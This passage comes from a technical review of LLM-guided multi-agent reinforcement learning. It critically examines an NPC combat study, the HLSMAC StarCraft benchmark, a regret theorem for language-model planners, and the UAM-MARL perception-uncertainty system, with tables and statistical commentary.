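In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) tested a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, on a laptop. Five agents, each with 60 health points, fight one scripted opponent with 300. The agents share one policy, which takes a tactic (surround, attack, flank or retreat) as an extra input.

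The language model receives five facts: the opponent's health, the squad's average health, the number of survivors, whether the opponent is moving, and its distance from the nearest agent. It then picks one tactic for the whole squad, so the policy has to produce any division of labour, as in LLMASC.

The policy learned what the tactics mean through hand-designed shaping rewards. In each training episode, a program picked a tactic at random and added a reward for following it. Surround, for example, rewarded agents according to their angle to the opponent. The first training run collapsed because the squad and an evasive opponent both ran away, which gave the squad the Retreat reward without any fighting. Nair and Karim then halved three of the four shaping rewards and stopped using Retreat in training against two of the opponents.

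They compared this squad with one that trained without tactics, over 100 games against each of three opponents. The aggressive opponent charges the nearest agent, the evasive one keeps its distance, and the balanced one switches between attacking and retreating. Each cell gives the result without the language model, then with it.

| Opponent | Squad won | Opponent won | Time ran out | Mean length |
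|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8% / 8% | 90% / 84% | 2% / 8% | 77.7 s / 66.5 s |
| Evasive | 90% / 93% | 1% / 3% | 9% / 4% | 78.3 s / 70.5 s |
| Balanced | 11% / 24% | 29% / 14% | 60% / 62% | 104.1 s / 105.8 s |

The squad's win rate did not change against the aggressive opponent, and the 3-point rise against the evasive one could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gain against the balanced opponent is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real.

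Nair and Karim chose game length as their main measure of how well the squad adapts, and predicted that games would be longer with the language model. This measure is confusing because a long game can mean that the squad survived longer or that it took longer to win. Games became significantly shorter against two opponents and longer only against the balanced one.

Even that increase may come from how the program recorded time. Most games against the balanced opponent reached the 120-second limit, and the median lengths were 120.00 and 120.01 seconds. The statistical test uses only the order of the times, so it counts a game of 120.01 seconds as longer than one of 120.00. If the two squads' timeouts consistently differed by that hundredth of a second, this alone could produce the whole increase.

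### Did the language model adapt?

The model chose Surround in 83.8% of its 2,430 decisions, with little variation between opponents. Nair and Karim acknowledge that a fixed Surround instruction might have worked just as well, but they did not test one.

The language model's contribution looks smaller still because of how the program encodes tactics. It represents Surround as 0, and the squad without a language model always received 0 as its tactic input. Both squads therefore had the same tactic input most of the time. Any difference in their behaviour at those times must come from their training, in which only one squad earned rewards for following tactics, including encirclement. The gain against the balanced opponent may thus come mainly from hand-designed reward shaping. Nair and Karim describe the language model as the only difference between the squads, but the squads also had different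 training rewards.

The planner was also slower than intended. The program requested a tactic every five seconds, but the planner made 2,430 decisions over 300 games averaging 81 seconds each, or one every ten seconds. The squad kept its previous tactic when no new answer arrived. A current model might choose more flexibly, but it would still need better information, because the prompt did not show whether the opponent was advancing or retreating.

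### StarCraft battles that need a trick

Choosing a tactic matters most when the obvious one loses. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 12 StarCraft II scenarios based on the *Thirty-Six Stratagems*, a classic Chinese collection of military tricks. In one scenario, the enemy is attacking the team's base, and the team's seven soldiers are too far away to save it. If the soldiers approach the enemy's base instead, the attackers turn back to defend it and arrive in scattered groups, which the soldiers can defeat one at a time.

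The conference version, *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of 21 MARL algorithms and four language models. The researchers tested the two approaches separately, so the results show the weaknesses of each on its own.

Nearly 80% of the algorithm-scenario pairings produced no wins. QMIX won more than 80% of games in two scenarios and almost none in the other ten. But another algorithm, dTAPE, won at least 82% in five scenarios, including 97% in the one with the besieged base. Algorithms can therefore learn some of these solutions by trial and error, without any description of the trick.

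The reward may explain some of the failures. In the settings that Hong and colleagues list, the team earns the usual SMAC rewards for fighting and winning, and loses points when its own units die. In one scenario, the team must sacrifice at least three of its 24 units to lure the enemy out of a strong position, so it loses points for a necessary first step. None of the 21 algorithms ever won this scenario. The study did not include a hand-designed reward for luring the enemy out.

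The language models did much worse, winning 3 of 432 games. They commanded the units directly, without trained policies to carry out the commands. Some prompts only named and explained the stratagem, others added the game's mechanics, and the most detailed also gave the solution. With the solution in the prompt, the models won 1 of 144 games, so failing to think of the stratagem was not their main problem.

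In one scenario, a team has to lower a barrier to let the enemy in, then raise it to trap them. GPT-5 kept raising and lowering the barrier, and the enemy escaped. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a diversion and the real attack at the same time, although the diversion has to come first. Hong and colleagues call these failures an "understanding-execution gap". They suggest that the software connecting the models to the game may lose information when it turns the game state into text and the models' text into actions. They could not separate bad plans from bad execution.

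*Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) describes a language model agent for full StarCraft II games that keeps track of its current strategy, such as attacking or defending, between decisions. It won 60% of games against the built-in opponent at level 7, while the baseline agent without this memory won none. Such a memory could help prevent an agent from repeatedly reversing a decision, as GPT-5 did with the barrier.

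## Planning with incomplete knowledge: a regret theorem and the UAM-MARL system

SAMA failed on FrozenLake partly because its planner had no information about where the holes were. In *From Words to Actions*, a purely theoretical paper, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate how much reward a team loses when a language model has to plan without information about how the environment works or what the agents can do. UAM-MARL, a later system for household robots, deals in practice with one part of this problem, unreliable perception.

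### Planner, actor and reporter

In the theory, a planner reads the task and the history and issues a subgoal. The actor, a trained policy, works on the subgoal for a fixed number of steps, whether or not it succeeds. A reporter then describes the resulting state in words, and the planner issues the next subgoal. Each episode has H rounds, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

The planner does not know a hidden variable z, which covers both the physics of the environment and the abilities of the actor. A plate that is too heavy and a robot that is too weak are therefore the same kind of unknown.

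Regret is the reward the team loses by not knowing z. After T episodes it is

Reg(T) = Σₜ [J(π\*) − J(πₜ)]

where J is the expected total reward of an episode, π\* is the best plan for someone who knows z, and πₜ is the plan used in episode t. If the best plan earns 1 per episode and the planner always earns 0.5, regret is 50 after 100 episodes and 100 after 200. This is linear growth, and it means the planner never improves. If regret grows with √T instead, four times as many episodes only double it, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

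### Averaging over experts

The theory makes a strong assumption about the language model's training text. It assumes that the text consists of records from many environments, that the next subgoal in each record is the one an expert who knew that environment would have chosen, and that z never appears in the text.

A model that predicts such text perfectly has to estimate from the history how likely each environment is, then weight each expert's choice by that probability:

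π(g | history) = Σ_z P(z | history) π\*_z(g | history)

Here g is a subgoal and π\*_z is the expert for environment z. The formula follows directly from the law of total probability.

Suppose two robots have to bring dishes to a table. If they carry the dishes separately, they earn a reward of 0.5 per episode. If they lift a loaded tray together, they earn 1 in environment A, where they can keep it level, and 0 in environment B, where they drop it. The planner initially assigns a 20% probability to A. The expert for A would choose the tray and the expert for B would choose separate trips, so the planner suggests the tray 20% of the time.

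While the robots make separate trips, A and B produce identical reports, so the probability stays at 20%. One attempt with the tray is enough to tell A from B.

### When following the suggestions fails

If the robots are actually in A, a planner that always picks the most likely subgoal never tries the tray, so it loses 0.5 in every episode and its regret grows linearly.

However, the planner that He and colleagues analyse draws its subgoals at random according to the model's probabilities. It makes separate trips for four episodes on average before it first tries the tray, so its expected regret never exceeds 2. Their example of linear regret therefore needs many more environments. It has N equally likely candidates, and a risky subgoal is the best choice in only one of them. The planner picks that subgoal with probability 1/N, which gives

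Reg(T) ≥ 0.5T(1 − 1/N)ᵀ

With as many environments as episodes, the bound is about 0.18T, which is linear. With 10 environments and 100 episodes, it is about 0.001. According to the paper's abstract, following the model's subgoals leads to linear regret, but the proof establishes this only if the number of candidate environments grows with the number of episodes. He et al. also acknowledge that Lee et al. had already shown in 2023 that a similar model achieves √T regret, on average over the environments it might face, without extra exploration. He et al.'s guarantee covers each environment separately.

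Real language models may explore less than this idealised planner. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Over 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. In a related task with several agents, prompting the models to balance exploration with using what they knew often did worse than choosing peers at random. A central planner faces a similar problem when it has to find out which agent is good at what.

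The wording of the options can also discourage exploration. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had models choose repeatedly among three fields with names such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". On a scale where 0 is the best possible regret and 1 the worst, OLMo-3.1 scored 0.01 when the names matched the yields and 0.97 when the best and worst names were swapped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 either way, the same as a classical exploration algorithm, though misleading names worsened its performance in a clothing task. Language model planners always work with meaningful names, and LEMAE's tests with random distractors did not cover mistakes caused by misleading names.

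Further training does not necessarily help. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on such choices earn more on average but are more likely to stop exploring too early.

### How much to explore

He and colleagues add a simple rule. In each episode, the planner ignores the model with probability ε and follows a separate exploration policy. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two probabilities, but the proof has them the right way round.)

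The rule has to balance two costs. Exploration itself costs at most HTε, since an exploratory episode can lose at most H. Exploring too little leaves the planner unsure which environment it is in, and the resulting loss is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If ε stayed fixed, the first cost would grow linearly. In environment B, for example, the robots would keep dropping trays at the same rate forever. Setting ε in proportion to 1/√T makes both costs grow with about √T, and the full bound is

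Reg(T) ≤ Õ(H^(3/2) √((T/η) log(c|Z|√T)))

where |Z| is the number of candidate environments, c is the largest ratio between their initial probabilities, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The remaining quantity, η, measures how well the exploration policy separates the two most similar environments. It is 0 if they produce the same reports and 1 if their reports never overlap.

The required exploration can be large. With 10 subgoals per episode, 100 equally likely environments and η = 0.1, the formula for ε sets exploration at 30% of episodes in a run of 10,000 and 3.4% in a run of a million.

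### Several actors

A corollary extends the result to a central planner with K actors. The hidden variable now includes the actors' joint behaviour, so the planner has to infer this as well as how the environment works before it can assign subgoals well. The regret bound grows by a factor of √K. If the actors' behaviours are unrelated, the number of possible combinations can multiply the bound by up to another √K, making it up to four times as large for four robots as for one. The proof by He and colleagues covers only a perfect language model and reporter.

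The tray example shows two further difficulties. First, the planner in the corollary queries the model separately for each actor's subgoal, without specifying what the others will do in that round. If each query has a 20% probability of returning A, the planner sends both robots to the tray only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and just one of them 32% of the time. SAMA and L2M2 avoid this problem because the model assigns work to all the agents in one reply.

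Second, the bound grows as √K only if η stays the same. Suppose lifting the tray takes all K robots, and the exploration policy gives each robot one of the two subgoals at random. On average, only one exploratory episode in 2ᴷ then tests the tray, so η is 1/2ᴷ. For six robots, this makes the bound eight times larger than if they always explored the tray together. A team therefore needs to coordinate its exploration too.

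### Assumptions that real systems may break

- **The true environment is one of the candidates.** The planner can only identify an environment that the training text covers. A new FrozenLake map may not be among them.
- **Exploration can tell the environments apart.** If the exploration policy never tries the tray, η is 0 and there is no guarantee. The theory also assumes that a failed attempt costs at most one episode's reward, but a robot may break.
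- **The prompt contains all earlier episodes.** L2M2's prompt leaves them out, so its planner cannot learn from one game to the next in this way.
- **The actors do not change.** In some of L2M2's experiments, the agents were still learning while the planner directed them, so anything it inferred about their abilities could soon be out of date.
- **The actors are competent enough for some plan to work.** The theorem holds for incompetent actors too, but regret compares the planner with the best plan for those same actors. If every plan fails, regret is zero.
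- **The reports are accurate.** For an imperfect language model and reporter, He and colleagues add a term H²TΔ to the bound, where Δ measures their errors. More pretraining data reduces Δ, but once training is over, the term grows linearly with T however much the planner explores.

Faulty reports can also hide failures. The reward in the theory depends on the report, and the best plan used for comparison relies on the same reporter. If the reporter describes a bowl as a cup, a team asked for a cup can deliver the bowl and still earn the full reward with no regret.

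### UAM-MARL: confidence scores for the planner

Song and Li designed UAM-MARL, short for Uncertainty-Aware Modality-Enhanced MARL, for this kind of error. Noisy perception can lead the planner to assign the wrong subgoal and then reward a robot for completing it. The system keeps LGC-MARL's planner, critic and dependency graph and adds three components:

1. An image network estimates the probability of each object or attribute that a robot might be seeing, and passes these confidence scores to the planner.
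2. A consistency checker compares each subgoal with the perception results. If their agreement does not exceed 0.7, the planner has to revise the subgoal.
3. A reward generator multiplies each part of the model-written reward by the corresponding confidence.

The reward is

R = Σₖ ωₖ pₖ rₖ

where rₖ is one part of the reward, ωₖ is its weight and pₖ is the confidence. There are four parts, for completing the task, coordination, safety and efficiency.

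Suppose the camera gives a 60% probability that an object is the requested cup and 40% that it is a bowl. If the checker uses the 60% directly, it rejects the subgoal, and the planner could first send the robot to look from another angle. If the robot delivers the object anyway and a cup is worth 10 points, it earns 6, which is the correct expected reward if a bowl is worth nothing.

The same multiplication is risky for penalties. If the safety part subtracts 10 points for a collision and the camera detects an obstacle with only 30% confidence, the penalty shrinks to 3. The robot then has less incentive to avoid collisions when it sees poorly. The method also depends on accurate confidence scores. If the network identifies a bowl as a cup with 95% confidence, the error would pass the check and earn 9.5 points.

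### Results with noisy perception

Song and Li tested the system in AI2-THOR, and their reported results use the same numbers of scenes, robots and runs as LGC-MARL's. They introduced confusion between similar objects, partly hid targets and removed some inputs, but do not report how often or how strongly they did so. In the table of success rates, the column for the full LGC-MARL comes from Jia and colleagues because Song and Li tested only reduced versions of it.

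| Scene | Models in dialogue | LGC-MARL without model-written reward | Full LGC-MARL | UAM-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

UAM-MARL leads the full LGC-MARL by only 2 to 3 percentage points. With 100 runs per scene, the average lead is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

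The baselines also probably did not face the same noise. Their figures are nearly identical to those of Jia and colleagues. Both papers list 154.54 ± 9.74 as the completion time for models in dialogue in the first scene, although Jia and colleagues measured seconds and Song and Li define the measure as environment steps. New runs with added noise would be very unlikely to reproduce such figures, so Song and Li probably took them from the earlier paper.

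The tests that remove one component at a time are more useful. The last column shows the success rate with noise divided by the rate without it.

| Version | Success rate | Conflicts per run | Noisy / clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UAM-MARL | 0.91 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| No uncertainty module | 0.83 | 4.5 | 0.68 |
| No consistency check | 0.85 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| No confidence-weighted reward | 0.86 | 4.0 | 0.73 |

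The success rates cannot come from noisy runs alone, because dividing 0.91 by 0.82 would give a clean rate above 100%. If they come from clean runs, noise reduces success to about 75% for the full system and about 56% for the version without the uncertainty module. If they mix both kinds of run, the noisy rates are somewhat higher than this. In either case, the confidence scores appear to help considerably.

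The result for the reward is harder to interpret because replacing the language model's reward with a heuristic one also removed the confidence weighting. Multiplying the heuristic reward by the same confidence scores would show whether the improvement requires the language model's reward. Song and Li also list a version of their system without any of the uncertainty components as a baseline, but give no results for it.

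### Caution is not exploration

UAM-MARL tests one of the theorem's conditions, faulty reports, but not the exploration rule. Its checker makes the planner revise doubtful subgoals, whereas the rule sometimes has the planner try them to learn more. Song and Li add random noise for exploration but describe no exploratory subgoals. They also measure success over separate runs rather than how regret accumulates as a team learns about one home.

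Other confidence-aware planners also focus on using available information better. In *UNCAP* (2025), a self-driving vehicle uses another vehicle's observation only if it makes the model more confident in its own plan. The planner in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses something closer to the theory's list of candidate environments. It extracts the assumptions in a language model's reasoning, arranges them in a decision tree and weighs them before choosing an action. In two multi-agent benchmarks, it outperformed planners that rely more on communication. But weighing assumptions cannot show whether the two robots can keep the tray level if the planner never has them lift it.
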